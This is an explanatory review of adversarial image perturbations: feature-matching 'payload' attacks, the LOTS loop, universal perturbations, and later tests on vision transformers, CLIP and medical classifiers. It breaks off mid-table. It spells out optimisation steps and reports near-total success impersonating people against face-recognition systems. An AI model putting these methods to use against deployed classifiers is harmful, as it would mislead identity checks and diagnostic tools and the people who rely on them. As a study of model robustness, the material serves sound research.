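# Hidden payload images: adversarial perturbations that make a classifier answer for an image people cannot see

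## How one picture can have two readings

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Someone who knows how a classifier works can change a photograph so slightly that it still looks the same to people, but the classifier responds as if it were a different one. Researchers have studied such inputs, mostly called adversarial examples, in neural networks since about 2013.

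In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) took a photograph of a car and a photograph of a dog called Max, and adjusted the car's pixels until a neural network represented the car photograph almost exactly as it represented the photograph of Max. The adjusted picture still looks like the car to a person. The car photograph is the cover image, the picture a person sees, and the photograph of Max is the payload image, the hidden picture whose label or description the network is meant to give. Papers also call these the source and the guide, among other names. The pixel changes are the perturbation, and the cover with the perturbation added is the perturbed image, which both the person and the network receive.

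A dog hidden in a photograph of a car is not faintly visible under the car, as it would be in a double exposure. Sabour and colleagues found no natural photograph in which the payload was perceptible after the change, and they saw little recognisable structure even in the perturbation by itself.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. The network in the experiments, Caffenet, takes images 227 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, which makes 154,587 numbers. Each layer of the network computes a new list from the previous one, mostly by taking weighted sums and then applying a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The list at an inner layer is the image's feature vector for that layer. The feature vector at FC7, a late layer, has 4,096 numbers. The last layer turns those 4,096 numbers into one score per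 category, and the category with the highest score is the label.

Training sets the network's weights using gradients, which give the direction and steepness of the change in error when each weight changes slightly. An attacker can run the same calculation while keeping the weights fixed and varying the pixels. The gradient then gives, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise the dog score, and how fast. One backward pass through the network computes all 154,587 slopes. The attacker changes each value slightly in the direction that raises the dog score, recomputes the slopes because they change with the image, and repeats. After each step, the program clips the result by moving any value that is too far from the cover, or outside the valid range of 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value.

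*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistaken prediction despite resembling a valid input to a human. The definition does not specify which mistake. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so the attacker may succeed just by getting a Siberian husky classified as an Alaskan malamute, which is easy and fairly harmless. A targeted attack aims at one chosen answer. Payload images need targeted attacks because an answer that is merely wrong would reveal nothing about the payload.

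The limit on how far a pixel value may move is the budget, written ε. If $x$ is the cover and $x'$ the perturbed image, the rule is

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

Sabour and colleagues used a budget of 10/255 for most of their images, which lets a colour value of 120 end up anywhere between 110 and 130. The rule is easy to enforce, but it is only a rough guide to visibility because it allows the same change in clear sky as in gravel. The researchers concede that there are better measures of what people can tell apart.

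Computing gradients requires access to the model's parameters (its weights). The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send queries and read the replies, and gray-box for anything in between. The car and dog pair is a white-box result. Without the parameters, an attacker can estimate gradients from the returned scores or search using the labels alone, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples to work on models they were not computed for. Query access also limits what anyone can verify, because a reply that contains a label shows whether the label changed but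 gives no information about the feature vector behind it.

### Two conditions for decoupling

People and model have come apart, or decoupled, when two things hold together:

- People judge the perturbed image as they judge the cover.
- The model answers the perturbed image as it answers the payload.

NIST's account of evasion attacks includes both conditions for the case of labels. The model puts the image in the class the attacker chose, and people still recognise it as part of the original class. Either condition is trivial to meet alone. An unaltered cover image of a car meets the condition on people, and an ordinary photograph of Max meets the condition on the model. People and the model must also normally be able to tell the two images apart, because otherwise the unaltered cover would meet both conditions.

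People must judge the picture as they would judge the cover, and the model must answer as it would for the payload. A person who notices some graininess but still says "car" meets the first condition, so the payload need not be completely invisible. The second condition depends on the model's own answer to the payload, even if that answer is wrong. If a network mistakes a photograph of a wolf for a husky, a picture of a car carrying that photograph as its payload should also be labelled "husky". An answer of "wolf" would suggest that something other than the payload was steering the result. To keep the reporting simple, Sabour and colleagues used only payloads from the training set that Caffenet labelled correctly, so their main experiments do not distinguish between matching the model's answer to the payload and matching the payload's correct label.

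### What it means to hide a payload

"The model answers as it answers the payload" can describe quite different achievements, depending on how much of the payload is involved.

The least demanding is a match of labels. Christian Szegedy and colleagues produced the first targeted examples of this kind for deep networks, and NIST credits them with the term "adversarial examples" as well. Their method, in the form that Wiyatno and colleagues give, looks for a perturbation $r$ that minimises

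$$c\,\|r\|_2 + \mathcal{L}(x + r,\; t),$$

where $\|r\|_2$ is the overall size of the perturbation, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error the network makes if $t$ counts as the correct answer, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. The only thing the attacker specifies about the outcome is $t$. If $t$ is "dog", no photograph of a dog enters the computation at any point, and there is no fact about which dog the picture now hides. An ordinary targeted attack therefore needs no payload image at all. Even where somebody had a particular photograph in mind, a label picked from 1,000 categories carries at most about ten bits of information, and thousands of other photographs would fit it equally well.

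Matching feature vectors requires more than matching a label. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that, unlike in the earlier method, the attacker has to supply an actual image and choose a layer. The perturbation then has to bring the cover's vector at that layer close to the payload's. This idea predates its use on neural networks. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites work by Tatu and colleagues that made any two images look nearly identical in SIFT, a hand-designed way of describing images by their local edge patterns. In a network where each layer takes its input only from the one before, everything after the matched layer depends on that layer's vector alone, so a close enough match there normally produces the same label too. A matching label does not ensure that the vectors are close. When Sabour and colleagues compared the two kinds of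 attack, images optimised for a label did not land close to the vectors of natural images, whereas images from their own feature-matching attack did.

Recovery means reconstructing the payload picture from the perturbed image alone. Matching features does not guarantee this. In the car and dog pair, two very different pictures have almost the same vector, so the vector alone is not enough to tell which one went in. By FC7 the network has reduced 154,587 numbers to 4,096, and a great many images must share each small region of the result. Sabour and colleagues ran the network in reverse to build pictures from feature vectors, and the pictures from the higher layers resembled the payload. That is good evidence about the features, but it falls well short of recovering the photograph of Max, because the procedure produces only one of the many pictures that would fit.

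Recovery can't be neatly ranked above the other two on a single scale, either. A decoder, a network trained to extract hidden content, might recover the payload from an image that an ordinary classifier still labels as the cover. In attacks on image resizing, shrinking the image is enough to produce the payload. So recovering the payload and changing a given classifier's label have to be demonstrated separately.

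### Swapping the payload

A simple way to distinguish these cases is to keep the cover, replace the payload with another image, recompute the perturbation by the same method, and see what changes with the payload.

Replacing Max with a teapot should change the label from dog to teapot, but this establishes fairly little because an ordinary targeted attack can do the same. Replacing Max with another dog of the same breed is more informative. A method that uses only the label will produce the same perturbation as before, apart from any randomness in the search. If the method matches features, the label should stay the same while the feature vector moves away from Max's and ends up near the new dog's. If the claim is that the hidden image can be recovered, the decoder should return an image recognisable as the new dog. If it returns much the same generic dog both times, it has recovered only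 the category.

Swapping the cover image while keeping the payload fixed tests whether people respond to the cover. If the cover changes from a car to a church, viewers should say "church" and the model's answer should stay the same.

Sabour and colleagues came close to running the test, although for another purpose. To show that success did not depend on the category, they paired each of 20 covers with every image in a payload set that included three photographs from each of 1,000 categories, so each cover was paired with several payloads that share a label. The perturbed image's vector was often closer to its payload's vector than any other image's was, even among images of the same category. A swap within a category should give this result if the features follow the individual picture. Their figures mostly pool the pairs and do not track one cover across different payloads, so this support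 is strong but indirect.

### How tiny changes add up

A classifier with no inner layers can show how changes of one or two steps out of 255 outweigh the car in a picture. Suppose its dog score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$. A colour image 224 pixels square, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose also that these values run from 0 to 1, that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that the budget is 2/255, or about 0.008.

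Changing one pixel value by the full budget moves the score by less than 0.0001. But the attacker knows the sign of each weight, and can raise the values with positive weights and lower the rest, so that every change pushes the score the same way (ignoring pixels that are already fully dark or fully bright and have no room to move). The total is

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{2}{255} \approx 11.8 .$$

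Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change, with the size as before. The pushes mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{2}{255} \approx 0.03 .$$

Both perturbations use the whole budget at every pixel, but the aligned one is 388 times as effective. Whether raising the "dog" score by 11.8 changes the label depends on how far ahead the "car" score was. Classifiers usually convert scores to probabilities by exponentiating them, in which case the rise multiplies the odds of "dog" by more than 100,000 against any category whose score has not changed.

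The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In general, the score shifts by the budget times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so with weights of a given size, the same budget can shift the score further in pictures with more pixels. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 on the same 0-to-1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is far larger than anyone would use on a photograph, but the digits are small and nearly black and white, and people can still read them. Random changes were also as weak in practice as the sum suggests. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial digits. After training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, it still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type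 of noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent. In the linear case the hidden message is only a label, because the best perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights and so is the same for every cover image and every dog. For the 3s and 7s, they remark that a human observer would not readily recognise the pattern as related to either digit.

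The linear argument is now best treated as a historical explanation of deep networks. Many of these networks are made of linear pieces joined at boundaries. If the argument held literally, a cover and its perturbed version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the direction of attack crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. This is stronger evidence against literal linearity than against the argument's arithmetic, because a score can climb steadily across many short pieces. Feature matching is harder to explain with the linear argument. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the cover and repeated the optimisation, the resulting images stayed much further from the payload's feature vector than those computed on the real network.

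## Copying the payload's internal representation

Feature matching changes a cover image until one inner layer of a network produces nearly the same output for it as for the payload. Sabour and colleagues brought the idea to deep networks in a paper first posted in November 2015. The networks they used are long out of date and their numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later attacks still use essentially the same calculation.

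With $x$ for the cover and $x'$ for the perturbed image as before, let $p$ be the payload and $\phi_k$ the function that turns an image into its feature vector at layer $k$. The problem is

$$\min_{x'} \; \|\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(p)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

To get the squared distance, subtract one vector from the other number by number, square the differences and add them up. No label appears in the formula. (Sabour and colleagues write the budget as δ.)

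### The loop, step by step

The simplest version is gradient descent with clipping, as Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, set it out:

1. Run the payload through the network once and store its feature vector at the chosen layer.
2. Start from an exact copy of the cover.
3. Run the current image through the network as far as the chosen layer, and compute its distance from the stored vector.
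4. Use the gradient of that distance to move each pixel value a little in the direction that shortens it, then clip to the budget.
5. Stop if the distance is below a threshold or the steps have run out. Otherwise go back to step 3.

The method uses the payload's pixels only in the first step. The loop does not reward an image for looking like the payload, so no faint dog appears in the picture of the car.

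The gradient in step 4 does most of the work. For half the squared distance, it is

$$J(x')^{T}\,\big(\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(p)\big),$$

where $J(x')$, the Jacobian, is a table of how fast each feature changes as each pixel value rises. Suppose one feature stands at 1 and the payload's value is 3. That mismatch pulls on each pixel value in proportion to the pixel's influence on the feature, and a larger mismatch pulls harder. Each pixel value then moves according to the sum of all the pulls on it, 4,096 of them at layer FC7 of Caffenet. The full table for that layer would have about 633 million entries, but a backward pass yields the product without writing the table out.

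Sabour and colleagues used a more elaborate optimiser, L-BFGS-B, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the slopes are changing and so can aim its steps better. It also keeps the change to each pixel within the budget.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, considered that optimiser too computationally demanding for practical use and replaced it with a simpler loop, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS). In every round, LOTS divides the gradient by its largest entry, so that the most affected pixel value moves by one level out of 255 and the others by less. It applies these steps to a copy of the image with fractional pixel values and tests a second copy rounded to whole numbers. Without the fractional copy, a pixel value that needed to move by 0.2 a round would be rounded back each time and never change.

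LOTS sets no limit ε on the perturbation. The change stays small because the loop stops as soon as the rounded copy is close enough to the target or the network gives the desired answer. After $n$ rounds, no pixel value has moved by more than $n$ levels. Rozsa and colleagues gave up after 500 rounds, and report that attempts needing more produced highly visible changes.

The target can also be an average of several photographs' feature vectors. Face recognition systems often store such an average for each enrolled person and accept a new photograph if its vector is near enough. Rozsa and colleagues took single photographs of twelve people and tried to pass each off as every one of some 2,600 others, using thresholds that would normally admit one impostor in 1,000. Every attempt succeeded against the systems that compared vectors, and about 98% succeeded against the same network's own classification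 layer. The result makes sense, because a system that compares vectors decides on exactly the quantity that LOTS minimises. This attack has no single payload image, however, since the target averages up to 50 photographs.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, used the same method to attack Openmax, a replacement for a classifier's last layer that can answer "unknown". Openmax compares an image's vector with the average vector of each class. Openmax was more resistant than the usual last layer when LOTS targeted a class directly, but equally vulnerable when LOTS targeted the class averages. They tested only a dozen images, but with about 1,000 target classes for each.

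### How close the match came

Sabour and colleagues' basic test used 100 random pairs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They perturbed each cover to match its payload's FC7 vector in Caffenet, with a budget of 10/255. Caffenet gave the perturbed image the payload's class in 95% of cases and never the cover's class. On other networks, including two trained partly or wholly to recognise places, the figure was 97% to 100%. With 100 pairs per network, the sampling error is around four points, so the difference between 95% and 97% means little.

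The vectors did not match exactly. At this budget, the distance from the perturbed image to the payload averaged 12% of the original distance between cover and payload. At 5/255 it was 32%. The perturbed image was still much closer to the payload than other images of the payload's class were to their own nearest neighbours. Only 8% of perturbed images remained as close to their cover as two photographs of the cover's class typically are to each other.

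Distances can mislead when some regions of feature space are more crowded than others, so the researchers also compared neighbours. Excluding the payload itself, they found the three images nearest to the perturbed image and the three nearest to the payload. On Caffenet, all three neighbours matched in 71% of pairs, and at least two matched in 95%. The network trained on places had the most matches, at 91% and 100%.

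A vector can be close to the payload's and still be unusual if it lies in a direction where no photograph's vector lies. To check for this, Sabour and colleagues fitted a Gaussian (a bell-shaped probability distribution), centred on the payload, to 15 of the payload's 20 nearest neighbours. They compared the perturbed image's likelihood under this distribution with the likelihoods of the other five neighbours and of the neighbours ranked 41st to 50th. The perturbed images fitted the distribution well. A second test, which compared directions to the 15 reference images and did not assume a Gaussian, gave similar results. But both tests are centred on the payload, so a vector very close to the payload's should do well on either, and the tests add less to the distance results than they seem to.

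The reconstructions show more clearly where in the network the change happens. The researchers made three perturbed versions of a cover by matching the payload at FC7, at a middle pooling layer (P5), and at the third convolution layer (C3). They then ran the network in reverse from each of those layers. The pictures recovered from lower layers looked more like the cover, and those from higher layers looked more like the payload. In almost all cases, the payload began to appear at the layer where the optimisation had matched it. Matching at C3 produced a mixture of the two pictures at that layer.

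An image matched to the payload at FC7 still has early-layer representations close to the cover's, and the effect of the perturbation grows from layer to layer. Matching early layers is harder. At the second convolution layer, a budget of 10/255 left 66% of the distance to the payload's representation, and Sabour and colleagues raised the budget for low layers. They found no simple relation between a layer's size and the closeness of the match, so the large number of values to match in early layers (186,624 at that layer, more than the number of pixel values) does not seem to explain the difficulty.

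### How label-only images differ

Sabour and colleagues compared their images with those from Szegedy's label-only attack in three ways.

The neighbourhood test checked whether images in crowded parts of feature space had nearest neighbours that were also in crowded parts. The feature-matched images did, as expected if they sat right beside a natural photograph. For label-only images, the crowding around an image was poorly correlated with the crowding around its nearest neighbour. The likelihood test supported this result, because a Gaussian fitted around a label-only image's nearest neighbour did not describe the label-only image well.

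The third comparison concerns active units, those with an output above zero. The researchers counted the units active for the cover, the perturbed image or both, and computed the share that were active for both:

| Layer | Feature matching | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution layer | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolution layer | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolution layer | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

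A label-only attack keeps much of the classifier's internal response to the cover image and adds enough to change the decision. Feature matching replaces most of that response with the payload's.

Some of this contrast may come from how far each attack goes. The label-only method searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it stops just after the image enters the new class. Feature matching keeps moving the image towards the payload for as long as the budget allows. The paper does not test a label attack that uses the same budget to make the network as confident as possible, which might have moved the image further. Label-based examples also move in feature space, and *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the great majority end up closer to real images of the target class than the two classes are to each other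 on average. The difference is better seen as one of degree, since both attacks move the image towards the payload's class, but only feature matching reliably brings it to one particular photograph.

### Two tests of the cause

To test whether the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues explains feature matching, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its straight-line approximation at the cover,

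$$\phi_k(x') \approx \phi_k(x) + J(x)\,(x' - x),$$

and minimised the distance under this approximation with the same limit on the pixels. If the approximation held across the whole budget, the resulting images should have matched the payload on the real network too. They got no closer than 80% of the original distance. The ordinary loop, at the larger budgets, cut the distance to half or less even at the second convolution layer.

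The result rules out a strong version of the linear explanation, in which the slopes at the cover remain good enough all the way to the payload's vector. A weaker version, based on many short linear pieces, is still possible because the ordinary loop remeasures the slopes at every step. The test is also stricter than the original argument requires, since that argument was about moving a single score. A linear approximation too crude to get 4,096 numbers right at once could still be good enough to change a label.

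Evidence from newer networks is more favourable to linearity. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, studied ImageBind, a model that gives images, text and other inputs comparable feature vectors. Its image part is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others. The Jacobian's predicted rates of change agreed well with the measured ones, and the feature vector changed roughly in a straight line between the original and the matched image. This doesn't overturn the earlier test, because Salman and colleagues did not optimise against a frozen approximation and then check the result on the real model. The Jacobian also differed notably between the two images, which is a reason to expect that a frozen approximation would go wrong somewhere.

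Sabour and colleagues' second test asked whether training is to blame. They gave Caffenet random weights, in one version drawn from the distribution that normally starts its training, and in another adjusted to be orthonormal (at right angles to one another and of equal length). Then they ran the same attack. The table gives the distance that remained between perturbed image and payload, as a fraction of the original distance between cover and payload:

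| Layer | Weights | ε = 5/255 | ε = 10/255 | ε = 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC7 | trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | random, orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Second convolution | trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Second convolution | random, orthonormal | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Second convolution | random | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

At FC7, small pixel changes brought two images' vectors together as easily in the orthonormal network as in the trained one. A network therefore does not need to have learned anything from photographs for this to work, and the researchers cautiously conclude that the architecture may be a significant factor. But a random network has no meaningful categories, so this experiment has no equivalent of a car being classified as a dog. The fractions also do not show how far apart the vectors were to begin with. If a random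 network gives all photographs fairly similar vectors, closing 88% of the gap between two of them is less of an achievement than in a network that has learned to keep cars and dogs apart.

Later theory connects the two tests. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that deep networks with random weights have adversarial examples because the functions they compute are very close to linear over a fairly large region around an input. (ReLU is the step that replaces negative results with zero.) For a linear function $f$, the shortest change that brings the output to zero has length $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, which is tiny compared with the input when there are many dimensions, and any further step flips the sign. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to other non-linear steps. So near-linearity explains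 at least some of the weakness of random networks, even though the linearisation test seemed to count against that explanation in a trained one. However, the proofs are about flipping the sign of one output, and matching thousands of features is much harder. Neither the experiments nor the theory settles why matching features works as well as it does.

### Where matching failed

The method often failed on small or simple pictures. With LeNet, an early and much smaller network, Sabour and colleagues succeeded on some handwritten digits and some low-resolution photographs. On others they had to allow larger perturbations, until traces of the payload became visible. They suggest that network depth, the area of the picture that each unit responds to, or the type of image might be responsible. The number of pixels is another possible cause. A standard digit image has 784 values and a Caffenet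 input has 154,587, so if small changes work by adding up, a digit image has far fewer of them to add.

After Caffenet was fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, matching at FC7 often stopped well short of the payload's representation, although matching the final class scores still worked. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had distorted FC7 so that distances there no longer meant much.

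The images were also specific to the network they were made for. Other networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually did not give them the payload's label, so most of these errors don't count as decoupling. For example, a second network might mislabel the car without labeling it as a dog. Transferring the same payload to models that the attacker can't inspect, including commercial ones, took additional techniques.

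### Vision transformers and later measurements

*Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (Salman, Shams and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the later tests, also on ImageBind. It used Imagenette, a set of 13,394 ImageNet photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. ImageBind labelled 99.38% of the originals correctly by comparing each image's vector with the vectors of the ten class names. The researchers then matched every photograph to a representative image from each of the nine other classes, for a total of more than 120,000 attacks. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model assigned the images to the payload's class with high confidence.

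The method had hardly changed, though it took 3,000 to 25,000 steps depending on the step size. Salman and colleagues monitored the average change per pixel instead of capping the largest one, and relied on their own judgment that the difference was invisible. Having ten classes also makes things easier than having 1,000. Even so, 0% over so many attempts makes it hard to argue that newer architectures had solved the problem. In their earlier paper, Salman and colleagues also showed examples of successful matches on five other families of vision transformer, but gave no success rates.

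Figures were lower for medical images. Shams and colleagues matched photographs of retinas, blood cells and skin lesions to images with a different diagnosis, using perturbation budgets of 0.02 and 0.10 (about 5/255 and 26/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). The model assigned the payload's correct label in 73% to 85.5% of cases. The perturbed images' average cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way) was 0.77 to 0.93 with their payloads and 0.20 to 0.37 with their covers.

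Shams and colleagues counted an attack as a success when the model's answer matched the payload's true diagnosis, not the model's own answer to the payload. On one set of retina photographs, the model was right only 81.3% of the time without an attack, so even a perfect copy of the payload's vector would score about 81%, not far above the measured 74% to 76%. The other retina set has only two labels, normal and diseased, so any wrong answer counts as a match. Raising the limit on pixel changes fivefold barely changed the results on either set, which suggests that this limit was not holding the attack back. No doctor examined the images, and the evidence that they still looked the same comes from numerical similarity scores.

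Random noise exposes a difference between matched images and ordinary photographs that the tests on Caffenet could not. When Salman and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to their matched images, the model still gave the payload's class, but at 0.03 it classified most of the disguised parachutes as parachutes again. Untouched photographs in the same experiments kept their correct labels up to 0.3. Sabour and colleagues had found that a matched image's feature vector looks like that of a natural photograph, and that may well be true of ImageBind too. But in pixel space, the region where the classification holds is much smaller around a matched image than around a photograph, so a small random change is enough to alter it.

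It is still unclear how much we can learn about other networks from a match in one. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) studied six CLIP-type models, which learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Their attack moved an image's vector towards that of a text description, rather than a payload image, and away from that of the cover's class, but the same question applies. They measured the outcome on a separate classifier not used in the attack, taking the rise in the intended category's score minus the average rise for 16 random categories. For comparison, mixing each cover half and half with a real photograph of the target gave about 5.4 on this measure.

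With a budget of 4/255, the separate classifier's score rose by only 0.08 to 0.39 for all six attacked models. Even at 64/255, a change far too large to hide, attacking ordinary CLIP raised the score by only about 0.8. Attacking models that had received extra training on adversarial images raised it much more, by up to 5.2. For ordinary CLIP, the distance an image's vector moved towards the target was not correlated with the rise in the separate classifier's score.

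Yang and Zhou also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that resembles the Caffenet reconstructions. An independent classifier recognised the target in none of the adversarial images, but recognised it in 64% of the pictures that a generator produced from those images' feature vectors.

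## Perturbations that override any cover image

Feature matching needs a new computation for every pair of cover and payload. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that alters a classifier's answer on most pictures, including pictures not used to compute it. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced such perturbations in 2017. A pattern that works on a car, a church and a washbasin can't depend on the details of any one of them, so the classifier is more likely to be responding to something in the pattern itself.

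### Averaging over many covers

The original method took training pictures one at a time, found a small change that pushed each picture into another class, and accumulated these changes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, used a simpler loop:

1. Start with a perturbation that is zero everywhere.
2. Draw a random batch of covers and add the current perturbation to each.
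3. Compute how the classifier's error on each perturbed image depends on each value of the perturbation, and average these gradients over the batch.
4. Adjust the perturbation according to the average, then clip it to the budget.
5. Go back to step 2 with a new batch.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, give a targeted version. With $r$ for the perturbation, $t$ for the chosen label and $\mathcal{L}$ for the error if $t$ counts as correct, it is

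$$\min_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(x + r,\; t)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |r_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

The only difference from an ordinary targeted attack is $\mathbb{E}_x$, the average over covers. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the "sea lion" score on half the covers and lowers it by the same amount on the rest. The average effect is zero, so the pixel stays as it is. A change builds up only if it helps on average across the batch.

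Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations with a budget of 10/255 on ImageNet's training photographs and tested them on separate photographs. The perturbations fooled five networks on 86% to 94% of the test photographs. Perturbations aimed at the label "red panda" produced that label on 69% to 82% of the photographs. Like other label-only attacks, this one has no payload image.

### Covers that act like noise

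If $M$ is the network's output, Zhang and colleagues claim that

$$M(x + r) \approx M(r).$$

The network responds to the cover image plus the perturbation roughly as it responds to the perturbation alone, while people respond to the combined image as they do to the cover.

The evidence began with an earlier paper from the same group. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, looked at all 1,000 of a classifier's scores instead of only the highest. They recorded the scores for one input $a$, for another input $b$, and for the sum $c = a + b$, and then measured how closely the scores for the sum followed those for each part. Their measure was the Pearson correlation,

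$$\rho(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\,\sigma_{L_c}},$$

where $L_a$ and $L_c$ are the two lists of scores. It is 1 when the lists rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they have no linear relation.

They first tried the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, using the VGG19 network. In 445 pairs, VGG19 gave the sum the label of one of its two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the label matched neither photograph, and the two correlations were closer together. So the measure seems a reasonable guide to which part of a mixture dominates.

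Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to a cover photograph left its scores similar, with a correlation of 0.91 between those before and after. The scores for the noise alone had little relation to those for the noisy photograph. With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" instead, the perturbed image's scores followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with the cover's. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated its cover, but less strongly.

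By contrast, when a perturbation was made for one cover, the classifier's scores for the perturbation alone were only weakly related to its scores for the perturbed image. The perturbed image's scores still resembled the cover's, even though the label had changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains features and that covers act like noise to it, whereas a perturbation made for one cover forms features only in combination with that cover.

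The main plots use one randomly chosen cover and one target label, which is weak support for such a general conclusion. A better test is to change the photographs used in the averaging, which should hardly matter if covers are only noise. The researchers computed perturbations for eight target labels using ImageNet and three unrelated photograph collections, one of which contained only scenes. On the VGG16 network, the average success rate was 75.0% with ImageNet and between 73.4% and 75.1% with the others. The largest drop across five networks was about seven percentage points.

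Plain white images and random noise gave worse results than photographs when used as covers, so the perturbation apparently has to be optimised against disturbances that resemble real pictures.

Another limit is that these perturbations work across cover images but rarely transfer between networks. When Zhang and colleagues moved a "sea lion" perturbation between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19, it produced "sea lion" in 14% or 45% of cases, depending on the direction. Between any other pair of networks, it did so in under 2%. Universal attacks on commercial models therefore need more than a perturbation transferred this way.

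### A message in the perturbation or in the sum

In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues ran 100 images through VGG19 and used cosine similarity to compare each layer's output for the perturbed image with its output for the cover alone and for the perturbation alone. With a universal perturbation, the output for the perturbed image was closer to the cover's output in only the first few layers. In later layers, its similarity to the perturbation's output was about 0.75. With perturbations made for one cover, similarity to the perturbation's output was about 0 at every layer.

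A cosine similarity of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so the "≈" in the formula is a loose approximation. The single-image perturbations serve as a control, and their near-zero result makes it unlikely that VGG19 gives all faint patterns similar outputs.

So only a universal perturbation carries a message without its cover image. Subtracting the car from Sabour and colleagues' perturbed image probably doesn't leave a code for Max. Zhang and colleagues did not measure feature-matching perturbations, but the matching loop computes every step from gradients at that particular car, so only the car and perturbation together should match Max. A universal "sea lion" perturbation still carries information the network can use without a cover, but that information is only a category.

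Independent work by Park and colleagues supports this distinction. Using ten broad ImageNet categories, they cut random 80-by-80-pixel patches from magnified universal perturbations. The patches that most often produced the target label by themselves also looked most like the target, showing parts of birds, cats' heads and outlines of cars. Shifting a single-image perturbation by more than eight pixels reduced its success to the 10% expected by chance, while universal perturbations kept part of their effect.

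In another experiment, Park and colleagues gave each training photograph a random label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and trained a new network on the result. The perturbations were the only useful clue to the labels. When tested on ordinary photographs with their true labels, networks trained with single-image perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, and those trained with universal ones reached only 23.2%. The networks therefore learned far more about what birds or cars look like in general from single-image perturbations, taken together with their covers. A classifier can recognize a universal perturbation without its cover, but the perturbation contains less that helps it classify real photographs.

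Perturbations averaged over 16 covers already reduced accuracy to 34.3%, but recognisable shapes became obvious only with about 64 covers or more.

### Coarse shapes and fine detail

Zhang and colleagues use spatial frequency to explain how a pattern limited to 10 levels out of 255 can dominate a whole photograph. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad waves that make up coarse shapes and smooth shading, and high frequencies are narrow waves that make up sharp edges and fine texture. Most of the energy in a natural photograph is at low frequencies. If the network is much more sensitive to high frequencies, a faint pattern of fine detail can outweigh a strong pattern of coarse shapes.

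Hybrid images test this directly. A hybrid joins the low frequencies of one photograph to the high frequencies of another, and the bandwidth sets where the cut falls. At bandwidth 12, the coarse part keeps only waves that repeat at most six times across the picture, and everything narrower comes from the other photograph. To people, hybrids look more like the photograph that supplied the coarse shapes. The table shows how often VGG19 gave the correct label of each photograph, first for the two filtered photographs separately and then for the hybrid:

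| Bandwidth | Fine detail alone | Coarse shapes alone | Hybrid: label of fine detail | Hybrid: label of coarse shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.1% | 16.1% | 16.0% | 0.9% |
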